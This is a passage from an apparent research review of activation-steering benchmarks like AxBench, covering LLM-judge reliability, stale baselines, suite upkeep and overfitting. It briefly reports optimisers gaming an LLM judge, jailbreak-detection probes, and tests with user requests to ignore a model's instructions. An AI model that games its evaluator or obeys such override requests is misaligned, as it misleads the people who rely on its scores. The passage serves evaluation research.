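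A larger study suggests that judges are better at comparing methods than at rating single answers. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, had 23 people rate 296 answers from four steering methods and an unsteered model. The people and the judge, here Qwen2.5-32B, ranked all five in the same order. On individual answers, their ratings had correlations of 0.55 for concept, 0.55 for relevance and only 0.19 for fluency. The fluency correlation is low partly because the judge was stricter. People gave 77 per cent of the answers full marks, which left little variation to correlate, while the judge gave 59 per cent of them a 1. A 1 for fluency lowers the final score of even an otherwise perfect answer.

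The matching order from the people and the judge is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team's own method was far ahead. It scored 1.01 with both, while the runner-up scored 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other. Most answers also had only one human rater. The study doesn't show that a judge could correctly order two methods whose scores are 0.05 apart.

Other comparisons between judges and human raters found different weak points. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared its judge's ratings with its authors' own ratings of 1,200 steered texts. Agreement was adequate on concept and fluency but lower on relevance. In 176 cases, the judge rated the link to the instruction as strong and the authors rated it as weak. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an agreement coefficient of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and one person on 50 answers. *Steering Without Breaking*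 (2026) reports much higher agreement, 97 per cent on topic and 99 per cent on sentiment, though only 73 per cent on fluency. But its annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge's rating instead of giving their own, which makes agreement more likely.

### Wrongly assigned zeros

A wrong zero affects an answer's AxBench score more than other errors, because it makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen list four answers in which they think the judge missed the concept, including the one about a horse and the one with a Spanish code comment. A better concept rating would have raised only the horse answer above zero, because the other three also got a zero for fluency or relevance. It would also have changed the score of another of their examples. With a latent for ornithology turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows,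 and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but even a low rate would matter for methods with low scores. Any nonzero answer scores at least 1, so if 5 per cent of the SAE baseline's answers had wrongly received a zero, correcting them would raise its average by at least 0.05, from 0.165 to about 0.215. That is nearly a third higher, though still far below prompting's score. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge a few rated examples, since AxBench's judge gets only written instructions.

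### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge often changes the numbers but not the main conclusion. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared nine steering methods using DeepSeek and GPT-4o as judges. The best method's gain was 15.25 per cent with one judge and 15.42 per cent with the other. The correction proposed in the paper helped with every type of steering direction under both judges, except for directions from probes under GPT-4o. Ratings of individual answers were much less stable, and rewording the judge's instructions changed them about as much as switching to another company's model.

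Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, found that capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak but disagreed most about those in the middle. Stronger judges generally gave lower scores, so the paper advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. AxBench's leaderboard does this with the filtered SAE.

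*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that even a new version of the same judge can change the general level of the scores, the order of the items and how finely the judge distinguishes between them, each independently of the others. It recommends first running the new judge on a fixed set of items that the old one has already scored. If only the level has changed, maintainers can convert the old scores. If the order has changed, they have to rescore everything, and if the new judge can no longer tell the items apart, they shouldn't use it.

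### Seeds, intervals and paired comparisons

Researchers can deal with much of this noise by repeating the training as well as the evaluation, since the training seed can matter more. Training SAEs repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Chanin used three seeds per variant for his short runs, which took about three hours each on an H100, but only one for his long runs, which took about 12 hours.

Yang and colleagues compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They draw concepts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this 5,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. The interval shows how much the score depends on the choice of concepts. It doesn't include variation from retraining a method, generating new answers or judging the same answers again, so it understates the full uncertainty.

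Comparing methods on the same concepts and instructions makes small differences easier to detect. Some concepts are harder than others for every method, and subtracting one method's score from the other's on each concept removes much of this shared variation. If both methods' scores have variance σ² across concepts and correlation ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, that is 0.4σ², compared with 2σ² if each method had its own random set of concepts, so a paired test needs only a fifth as many concepts for the same precision. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering*, for example, reports a gain of 7.42 percentage points with a p-value of 0.0016, using a paired bootstrap on only 100 questions.

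## Baselines that go out of date and how suites are maintained

Confidence intervals and repeated runs show how much a score varies within one set-up, but they don't account for changes after publication. A baseline's published score stays fixed while researchers learn to tune the method better, libraries change, and newer models and judges replace the ones used to produce it. A new method can then beat that score even if the old method would do just as well when rerun under current conditions.

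Sometimes the choice between a copied score and a fresh one decides which method wins. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested steering methods on formatting instructions, such as writing an answer in three sections. For an earlier method by Stolfo and colleagues, they give both the published accuracy and the accuracy they got by running its code. One version of their own method, S-PSR, falls between the two on some models:

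| Model | Earlier method, published | Earlier method, rerun | S-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 30.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.1 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.9 | 30.8 | 47.5 |

On Gemma-2-2B, S-PSR scores 8.9 points above the baseline's published result but 0.1 below the rerun. On Phi-3-mini, it scores below the published result but above the rerun. Heyman and Vandeputte don't explain the differences, and other versions of their method beat both results. They reran the baseline's code only to rate the coherence of its answers, and could have copied the published accuracy if they had needed nothing else.

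### LoRA on AxBench

In AxBench, LoRA scored 0.637 on Gemma-2-2B for the layer-10 concepts and 0.641 for the layer-20 concepts. The layer identifies the SAE that supplied the concepts, not the place where LoRA changes the model. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte reported a new best score of 0.871 on the layer-20 concepts for A-PSR, which imitates the effect of a prompt at every layer. Their table includes LoRA's 0.641, copied from the AxBench paper. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, reported 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts, using the same judge model and prompts.

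It would be easy to conclude that LoRA had been the best method all along, but the two LoRA scores come from quite different set-ups:

| | AxBench | Newer LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 from each layer | 500, apparently those from layer 20 |
| Adapted weights | Attention output matrices; layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 listed | Every linear matrix in every layer, by default |
| Rank | Not given | 8 |
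| Learning rates tried | 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.001 | Four, of which 0.0006 won |
| Data for choosing the rate | 10 concepts | For each concept, the other 499 |
| Objective | Make the positive answers more probable | The same, by default |
| Positive examples per concept | 72 | Apparently 48 |
| Training length | 3 to 48 passes through the data, in batches of 18 or 36 | 250 to 800 steps in batches of 4, by default |
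| Test instructions | General requests from Alpaca-Eval | Two of each concept's own held-out instructions |
| Longest answer | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |

The entries marked "by default" are the newer paper's general settings, which its appendix on AxBench doesn't repeat.

Several of these differences probably explain little. The objective seems to be the same, and the newer LoRA apparently had fewer examples. Its learning rate was one of the four Stanford NLP tried, although the best rate can depend on the other settings. Rank probably doesn't explain much either. On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* found that raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by only 0.003.

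The number of adapted matrices is a more plausible explanation. If AxBench adapted all four listed layers, the newer LoRA has about 75 times as many trainable parameters at the same rank, given Gemma-2-2B's dimensions. Heyman and Vandeputte have indirect evidence that this matters. They trained a constant steering vector to make the positive answers more probable, and it scored 0.504 at one layer and 0.792 when they trained a separate vector for every layer.

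The tests also differ in ways that could favour the newer LoRA. A concept's own instructions probably resemble its training examples. For a programming concept, they may well be programming requests, which make it easier to mention the concept and stay relevant. A 64-token answer also has less room to become repetitive than a 128-token one. According to the newer paper, "our levels are not its leaderboard numbers".

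The effect of the test can be estimated from a method that appears in both set-ups. DiffMean scored 0.180 at layer 20 in the newer paper and 0.178 in AxBench, which suggests that the change of test had little effect. But DiffMean fails on most concepts, so it could hardly show whether the newer test is easier for methods that usually succeed. The newer paper also used one steering strength for all concepts instead of choosing one per concept, which could have hidden an advantage from easier instructions.

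A second anchor comes from combining the two papers. The main method in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, called a shift adapter, is one trained constant vector per layer, nearly the same thing as Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors at every layer. It scored 0.867 in the newer test, while theirs scored 0.792 with AxBench's own evaluation script. A straight line through the two anchors converts a newer score s into an AxBench score:

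0.178 + (s − 0.180) × (0.792 − 0.178) / (0.867 − 0.180)

For s = 0.914, this gives about 0.83. The estimate is rough because the two teams trained and tuned their vectors separately, but it suggests that about 0.19 of LoRA's 0.27 gain would remain in the original test and that the rest comes from the change of test.

The published 0.641 is therefore probably far too low for a well-configured LoRA. It is still unclear whether LoRA beats A-PSR, because LoRA's 0.914 is above A-PSR's 0.871 but the converted 0.83 is below it. Settling this would require running both methods on the same instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte also listed a stronger LoRA, scoring 0.793, from Wu and Yu's work on RePS, a different training objective. A-PSR leads that LoRA by 0.078, about a third of its lead over the original.

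The full fine-tuning score in Heyman and Vandeputte's table, 0.714, is copied from Stanford NLP and covers only the first 20 concepts, while the scores next to it are averaged over 500. Stanford NLP didn't have enough compute to fine-tune the whole model for more concepts, and it ran full fine-tuning only on Gemma-2-2B.

### Ageing models and judges

Besides the Gemma models, AxBench depends on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, for both writing and judging. Either that model or the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote most of the concept labels, which Stanford NLP collected in November 2024. Far stronger models are now available for these tasks. One of them might write a better steering prompt, so the prompting baseline can go out of date even if Gemma stays the same.

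The scoring method also reflects what the judge could do at the time. When Stanford NLP asked for one overall rating, the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They therefore asked for three separate ratings and had the judge explain each one before giving it. A single, finer rating might work with a stronger judge, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

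Maintainers may not be able to keep the old judge, either. Stanford NLP used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini between December 2024 and January 2025, but requested it under the general name "gpt-4o-mini". A provider can point such a name to a different version, so someone who runs the same code later may get a different judge without noticing. Requesting the dated version avoids this until the provider withdraws it. Maintainers can keep running a judge with public weights, though it would also fall behind newer models.

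The test models are hard to replace because the suites depend on resources built for those specific models. Stanford NLP chose Gemma 2 for AxBench partly because public SAEs existed for it. Google had also released SAEs for the larger Gemma-2-27B, but their concept labels were not public, so AxBench stopped at 9B. Moving to a newer model requires training SAEs for it or finding existing ones, labelling the latents, and retraining the other baselines.

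### Whether rankings carry over to newer models

If methods kept the same order on every model, an old test model would do little harm. The AxBench scores in Heyman and Vandeputte's paper suggest that they don't, even between two sizes of Gemma 2:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| LoReFT trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
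| Vectors at every layer, trained on answers | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Vectors at every layer, trained to copy a prompt's effect | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR trained on answers | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |

A-PSR ranks first and the original LoRA last on both models, but the methods in between change order so much that the rank correlation over all nine is only about 0.22. From the smaller model to the larger, prompting rises from seventh to third, and HyperSteer, in which a second network computes the edit from a written instruction, rises from sixth to second. The vectors that copy a prompt's effect also rise, perhaps because copying a prompt helps more when the model follows prompts well. Someone who tested only the smaller model would have picked LoReFT over prompting, even though prompting ranks higher on the larger model.

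The two models also have different sets of concepts, so model size may not explain all of the change. Both models are from 2024, so this comparison can't show what would happen on current models.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* provides some evidence from newer models, though on ordinary question-answering and classification tasks instead of steering. Its 18 models range from small Qwen2.5 models to Qwen3.6-27B. The average accuracies of constant vectors and LoRA were within 0.011 of each other on every model. Constant vectors beat full fine-tuning on every model, but the lead shrank from 0.069 on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.011 on Qwen3.6-27B. Results from Gemma-2-2B would therefore have given the right order for these two methods on Qwen3.6-27B but overstated the gap between them.

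Those stable results depended on tuning the learning rate separately for each combination of model, method and task. The chosen rates differed by a factor of up to 50 for LoRA and 1,000 for the constant vectors. A maintainer who ran a baseline on a new model with the old settings could easily make the baseline look much worse than it is.

Large score gaps between methods seem safer to carry over to another model than small ones. DiffMean and plain SAE steering score far below the best trained methods on both Gemma models. Which method scores best can depend on the model, even when the test questions are the same. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of steering towards personality traits, with coherence held at the level prompting achieves, constant vectors at every layer beat A-PSR by 95.8 to 92.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, but A-PSR beat them by 96.4 to 91.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

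### What maintainers have done

The least disruptive update adds a metric and keeps the old one, as SAEBench's maintainers did with the 113 probing tasks. The old scores keep their meaning, and researchers can report both metrics. Removing a metric is harder. If the maintainers followed Chanin's advice and dropped SCR and TPP, anyone checking older papers that used them would still need the code.

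A handover, like that of TOFU and MUSE to OpenUnlearning, can keep a benchmark usable after its original team stops maintaining it. It also creates a second implementation, so new results from the shared framework may not be directly comparable with old results from the original code.

A baseline's score can also change while its name stays the same, as when one of MIB's integrated-gradients scores moved from 0.14 to 0.08. Lower is better on this metric, so a new method that scored 0.10 would beat the earlier score but not the later one. MIB's open leaderboard helps only if authors check it and each row lists the benchmark version used to produce the score.

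Adding new rows also doesn't update the old ones. AxBench's maintainers have little to do when someone submits a new method, but nobody has much reason to submit a better LoRA baseline. In the original paper, Stanford NLP said they intended to add tasks as labelling and steering methods improved. That would keep the tasks current but wouldn't correct the scores on the old ones.

A whole leaderboard service can also disappear. Papers with Code, a website owned by Meta that collected results for thousands of machine-learning benchmarks, closed in 2025. An archive can preserve existing results, but somebody still has to add new ones and correct mistakes. Keeping a leaderboard's data and the code that produced it in a public repository at least lets another group take over.

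### Who pays for upkeep

Judging is inexpensive. For a method with an adjustable strength, AxBench's full procedure on one set of concepts needs 210,000 ratings (500 concepts × 10 instructions × 14 strengths × 3 questions to the judge). Stanford NLP paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If each rating takes 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, a guess based on prompt length, the total is about $25. For LoRA, which has no strength to vary, it is under $2. A judge that cost twenty times as much would raise these totals to about $500 and $36.

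Training and staff time are the larger expense. Trying four learning rates on 500 concepts requires training at least 2,000 LoRAs, and more with several seeds. Maintainers also have to keep old code working with new libraries and find out why scores change. Grants from Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research behind AxBench, but a grant for creating a benchmark doesn't necessarily cover years of reruns.

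For now, the job of rerunning old methods often falls to researchers who need a baseline for their own work. Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained LoRA on AxBench to see how closely their constant vectors could match it, and Heyman and Vandeputte reran Stolfo's method to rate its coherence. Both teams produced a new score for an old method as a by-product. Suite maintainers could collect such scores with little effort if they gave credit for rerunning old methods, much as the Netflix Prize in effect rewarded retuning them.

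Maintainers can also save the answers for a new judge to rate later. For one method and one group of AxBench concepts, the full set is at most 70,000 answers of 128 tokens, or roughly 36 megabytes of text. A new test model or a better-tuned baseline still needs new answers.

### Comparability against currency

A benchmark that never changes lets readers compare papers from different years, but its models and baselines become less relevant over time. Updating it every few months can keep the baselines current, but then few papers will have used the same version. The usual remedies balance comparability and current baselines in different ways.

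Versioned releases take the least work. Maintainers assign a new version number whenever the data, judge, test model or baseline code changes, and attach that number to every score. This would prevent a table from silently mixing MIB's 0.14 and 0.08. Versioning doesn't strengthen old baselines, and each new version starts with an almost empty leaderboard.

Rerunning the baselines with each submission gives the fairest comparison. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tested LoRA and the constant vectors on the same concepts and instructions, so it could calculate a 95 per cent interval of 0.021 to 0.072 for LoRA's lead of 0.047. Nobody can calculate such an interval for A-PSR's lead over a LoRA score copied from another paper. Rerunning every baseline would exclude small teams, but a suite could require only the two or three strongest and one that takes little compute. It would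 also have to set a tuning budget, because teams would be running their competitors' methods.

A score with an expiry date stays in the archive but stops counting as a current comparison after that date. A fixed date is easy to enforce but somewhat arbitrary, since a carefully tuned score on an unchanged test can stay useful for years. It may be better for scores to expire after particular events, such as when the judge is withdrawn or the same method gets a much higher score. Under that rule, the 0.641 for LoRA would have needed a rerun once the RePS version reached 0.793.

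To convert scores from one version to the next, maintainers run the same few methods, called anchors, in both and compare the results, as with the LoRA estimate. The anchors have to cover the whole range of scores. DiffMean alone would have left LoRA's 0.914 almost unchanged, while adding the constant vectors lowered it to 0.83. If the anchors rank differently in the two versions, converted scores are too unreliable for close comparisons, and maintainers have to rerun the leading methods.

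AxBench's maintainers could reasonably keep the Gemma 2 version as a fixed archive and start a second version with a recent model and judge. Both versions could use prompting, DiffMean, constant vectors and a properly tuned LoRA as shared reference points. Maintainers would then rerun four methods for each release instead of more than ten, and new methods would have to beat the current LoRA score.

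## Whether baseline suites changed which methods get published

Maintaining a baseline suite is worth the effort only if researchers act on its results. If AxBench and similar suites have changed interpretability research, a larger share of new papers should now report results for prompting, fine-tuning or probes alongside their own method. Researchers should also be proposing fewer methods of the kinds that perform worse than prompting, some lines of research should be shrinking, and reviewers should be asking for missing baselines.

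Nobody appears to have measured whether baseline suites changed which methods get published. Information retrieval researchers checked their field by tabulating scores from more than a hundred papers at a time, but no similar count seems to exist for steering papers before and after AxBench appeared in January 2025. No one seems to have studied what reviewers demand, either.

The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to showing what was published before baseline suites. For the seven concepts that researchers steered most often, such as truthfulness and toxicity, its tallies total 83 successful experiments and two failed ones. A success meant a significant improvement over the unsteered model, so a method could succeed even if a one-line prompt worked better. The survey warns that failed experiments are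 less likely to be published, and says that a lack of unbiased comparisons often made it impossible to tell which method was best.

AxBench cites three papers from 2023 and 2024 in which prompting sometimes beat steering at making models truthful. It therefore didn't introduce the comparison with prompting, and a count of papers that make this comparison would already be above zero before AxBench.

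### Methods designed to catch up with prompting

The papers that introduced new methods on AxBench are more direct evidence because they explain what the methods were meant to fix. Stanford NLP had concluded that activation steering was still "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning but had not exhausted its potential. Three later methods were designed to close that gap. The table gives their scores on AxBench's layer-20 concepts.

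| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| *Concepts that HyperSteer had not seen in training:* | | |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

Wu and colleagues begin their paper on RePS with AxBench's result and suggest that the training objective was to blame. Developers train chatbots partly on preferences between answers, while the trained steering methods in AxBench had learned only to reproduce answers that contain the concept. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without (y). With steering switched on, training increases

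(β / |y⁺|) log p(y⁺) − (1 / |y|) log p(y)

where p is the steered model's probability for an answer and |y| is the answer's length. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept much less likely than the ordinary one. A second term trains the opposite behaviour, so that the model prefers the ordinary answer when the method removes the vector's direction from its activations.

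RePS usually improved on the old objective, but part of the progress came from better tuning. On the smaller model, LoRA scored 0.641 in AxBench and 0.793 when trained with RePS. Wu and colleagues also trained LoRA with the old objective, trying 72 combinations of settings and varying the steering strength during training, and it scored 0.723. A little under half of the gain therefore came from RePS. On the newer Gemma-3-27B, a vector trained with RePS scored 1.269, lower than prompting at 1.547.

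The RePS paper also added tests in which prompting might do worse. In ordinary suppression, where the model has to avoid a concept, prompting still won on the 27B model, by 1.258 to 1.031. A second test used 20 simple rules instead of AxBench's concepts and added user requests to ignore the model's instructions. There the RePS vector scored 0.734 and prompting at most 0.275. The second test is relevant to safety, but it is also an example of researchers responding to a strong baseline by measuring something else.

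Prompting also lets a user name a new concept without training anything, and Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tried to match this in *HyperSteer*. They trained a second network on about 16,000 concept descriptions. It takes a description and the main model's activations on the user's request, and produces a steering vector for that request. The abstract's claim that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting holds only for concepts it saw in training. On new concepts, it trailed prompting by about 0.15 on both models, though it still beat the published scores of ReFT-r1, which had trained on each concept it steered towards.

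### How A-PSR imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte treated a prompt as a kind of activation steering that the model performs on itself. To measure its effect, they ran the model on the same answer with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Most earlier methods instead add the same vector with the same strength at every token.

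Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), learns where to push. At each token it replaces the activation a with

a + α · ReLU(a · w + b) · z

where z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The middle factor is a small probe with learned weights w and constant b, which decides from the activation how strongly to steer at that token. If the probe's output is negative, the activation stays as it was. A-PSR does this at every layer. It trains all the layers together to minimise the squared difference between its activations and those the prompt produces.

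Heyman and Vandeputte also tested simpler versions, which help show where the gain comes from. Letting the strength vary from token to token added 0.088 to the score on the smaller model and 0.067 on the larger. Training A-PSR to reproduce the prompt's activations, instead of only the answers, helped more, adding 0.181 on the smaller model and 0.293 on the larger.

A-PSR can beat the prompting it imitates because, unlike a prompt, it has a strength setting, which AxBench tunes for each concept. Its advantage came from putting more of the concept into the answers. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

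A-PSR also copies the scores for ten of the 18 methods in its AxBench table from earlier papers. Six, including prompting, come from the original AxBench paper, three from the RePS paper and one from HyperSteer. All three papers report the same prompting scores for these concepts, and none reports a better prompt. Researchers were trying to beat the prompting score, so they had little reason to improve it.

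Heyman and Vandeputte reported their own prompting scores in their tests on formatting instructions. Prompting beat every form of steering on two of the four models, with accuracy of 85.7 per cent to 71.9 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. Adding single-layer PSR steering to the prompt raised accuracy on all four models, reaching 93.1 per cent on Gemma-2-9B.

AxBench clearly influenced these three papers, but RePS and HyperSteer are not independent of it. Zhengxuan Wu, AxBench's lead author, is also an author of both, and HyperSteer's code is in AxBench's repository. A-PSR, from Nokia Bell Labs, is better evidence that the prompting score changed what other groups worked on.

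### Other steering benchmarks

Later steering benchmarks have also included prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which compares two kinds of prompt with PCA, DiffMean and RePS. RePS went from being a new method on one benchmark to a built-in baseline on another in about a year.

SteerEval tests each goal at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the model first has to sound enthusiastic, then express that enthusiasm in a celebratory way, and finally use the word "hooray". The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B, out of 4, averaged over language features, personality and sentiment.

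| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that prompting is better overall. On this model, however, it leads only at the two more detailed levels, so a benchmark that tested only general aims would have found a tie.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) got the opposite result from AxBench. It tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, DiffMean scored 84.5 out of 100 and the better of two prompting baselines scored 67.7. Prompting did better in six languages, including Maltese, Georgian and Swahili.

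The prompting baseline was weak, however. It added one fixed sentence to the question, such as "Respond in German", while the steering methods used the best configurations found for them. Prompting scored only 7.1 when the target language was English. An instruction-tuned model should usually follow "Respond in English", so the set-up may have been faulty. Excluding English narrows the gap by only about two points, but a better-worded prompt might narrow it further.

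Other benchmarks test for different weaknesses. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others, and its modular code lets researchers combine parts of different methods. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes a method's settings in advance and tests whether it still works under stress without retuning. Yang and colleagues describe steering evaluation as still fragmented across methods and kinds of test, so an author can choose a benchmark that suits a new method.

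Authors can also choose their own baselines. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) was published more than a year after AxBench. It compares its method with constant steering, LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, but doesn't list prompting among its baselines.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The best-known change of direction concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAE work a lower priority. AxBench had appeared two months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the decision.

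Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard safety problems, they should already do something that simpler methods couldn't. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested the detectors on new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

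The team called these results "not enough to pivot on their own" and also cited negative results from three outside projects: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, another group on unlearning, and AxBench on steering. AxBench was therefore one of four negative results behind the decision. The team's own experiments, which included retraining SAEs in several ways, probably began before AxBench appeared. The probing and unlearning studies did not come from a suite, but SAEBench's maintainers turned both into tests.

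Some of the team's reasons were unrelated to baselines, including feature absorption, the lack of known true features to check SAEs against, and weak latent activations that are hard to interpret. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, the team's leader, describes a broader move away from trying to understand models completely and towards tasks with measurable results. He cites work at Anthropic in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

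SAE research continued after the decision, including at Google DeepMind. The team said it was not committed to giving up on SAEs, and it later released Gemma Scope 2, a new set for the Gemma 3 models. Other groups also continue to propose SAE methods. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) trains SAEs on query vectors, which the attention mechanism uses to select information for each token. The paper reports that its method matches or beats prompting. But Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas prepared their own data for two of the three tasks, finding paths through a grid and adjusting the difficulty of feedback to students, so the result can't be compared with AxBench's.

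ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has also accepted two critical papers, Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. That is encouraging, since researchers who study recommender systems had expected little reward for showing that an old method was good enough. But a shared suite doesn't guarantee many entrants. The circuit track of MIB's competition had three teams.

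### What happened after DomainBed

DomainBed, a suite from 2020, has had longer to influence its field. It covers domain generalization, in which a classifier has to work on a kind of data that was not in its training set. For example, a researcher might train it on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. Many specialised methods are designed to learn features that stay the same across these kinds of data. The simplest alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data and minimises the average error.

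Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. With settings chosen on data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy and the best specialised method 67.2. Under two other ways of choosing settings, no method beat ERM by more than one point.

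Their ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of household objects, it scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for the previous best. They attributed the gains to a larger network, more varied training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more data. They added that the same techniques might improve the older methods.

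Researchers kept publishing specialised methods, but some now reported ERM's score. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) copied its baseline scores from DomainBed's repository. Its own method beat ERM on most of the datasets it included, and it highlighted those datasets. It left out DomainNet, one of the datasets on which ERM had done much better than some rivals. The IRM method was an average of 1.0 point behind ERM in DomainBed's original results, but only 0.3 behind in the later table without DomainNet.

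*ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training (ERM) further and beat both the earlier ERM scores and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. ERM had been a strong baseline in 2020, but three years later its published score understated what it could achieve, as had happened with matrix factorization on MovieLens. DomainBed made ordinary training harder to ignore, but researchers kept publishing specialised methods, and the suite's main baseline became outdated.

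### Other explanations

Prompting would probably have become a more common baseline even without AxBench, because newer models follow instructions better. In Wu and colleagues' tests, prompting scored 0.731 on a 2B model and 1.547 on a 27B one, although the larger model was tested on different concepts and allowed longer answers. As prompting improves, reviewers are more likely to ask why anyone should edit activations instead.

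Convenience may also explain much of AxBench's use. Its ready-made data and scores, including the prompting score, save authors a lot of work. Adoption for convenience is still an effect of the suite, but it doesn't mean the prompting result changed anyone's mind about which methods are worth developing.

Published papers are a selected sample of the methods researchers tried. Someone whose method loses badly to prompting may abandon it, test it on a different benchmark or fail to get the paper accepted, and in each case the result never reaches the leaderboard. If several papers approach or beat the prompting score, methods could therefore have improved, or researchers could have stopped submitting the ones that scored worse.

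The evidence suggests that baseline suites had a limited effect on which methods got published. AxBench gave several research groups a specific score to beat, and at least one of them designed a method to imitate the top-scoring one. The evidence that benchmarks turned researchers away from SAEs is much weaker. It comes from one team, which cited AxBench as one of several reasons, and researchers still publish SAE papers.

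Counting the papers that use simple baselines, both in steering and in a neighbouring subject without a shared suite, could test this more directly. If simple baselines became equally common in both after January 2025, AxBench would be an unlikely cause. Conference submissions would be a better sample than accepted papers because they would include methods that performed worse than prompting and were never published.

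## Overfitting to a fixed suite

When researchers design methods to beat a suite's baseline scores, as several did with AxBench's prompting score, they can overfit to the suite without cheating. If a hundred teams each keep the changes that raise their scores, some of those changes will help only on that suite.

The most familiar kind of overfitting is to the test items. In a contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, one team semi-automatically adjusted its settings to raise its score on the public leaderboard, which it led. The team came eighth on data the organisers had held back, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

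A method can also overfit to the judge. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) used an automatic optimiser to improve a system against an LLM judge, with a configuration that came with existing software. The optimiser gamed the candidates' presentation to the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that this is likely because an optimiser favours cases where the judge's scores differ from true quality, since points are easiest to gain there.

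Flaws in a metric are a separate problem, since they remain even if every item is new and every rating is correct. MIB's CPR metric, for example, gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so a method can raise its CPR while describing the model less accurately.

Finally, a method can overfit to the list of baselines or attacks. Jørgensen and Hansen measured SAE steering partly by how close it came to AxBench's LoRA score, so their conclusion depends on how well Stanford NLP set up LoRA.

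Each kind of overfitting needs its own check. New test items can expose a method that has overfit to the old ones, but if the same judge rates the new answers, they won't expose a method that has overfit to the judge.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

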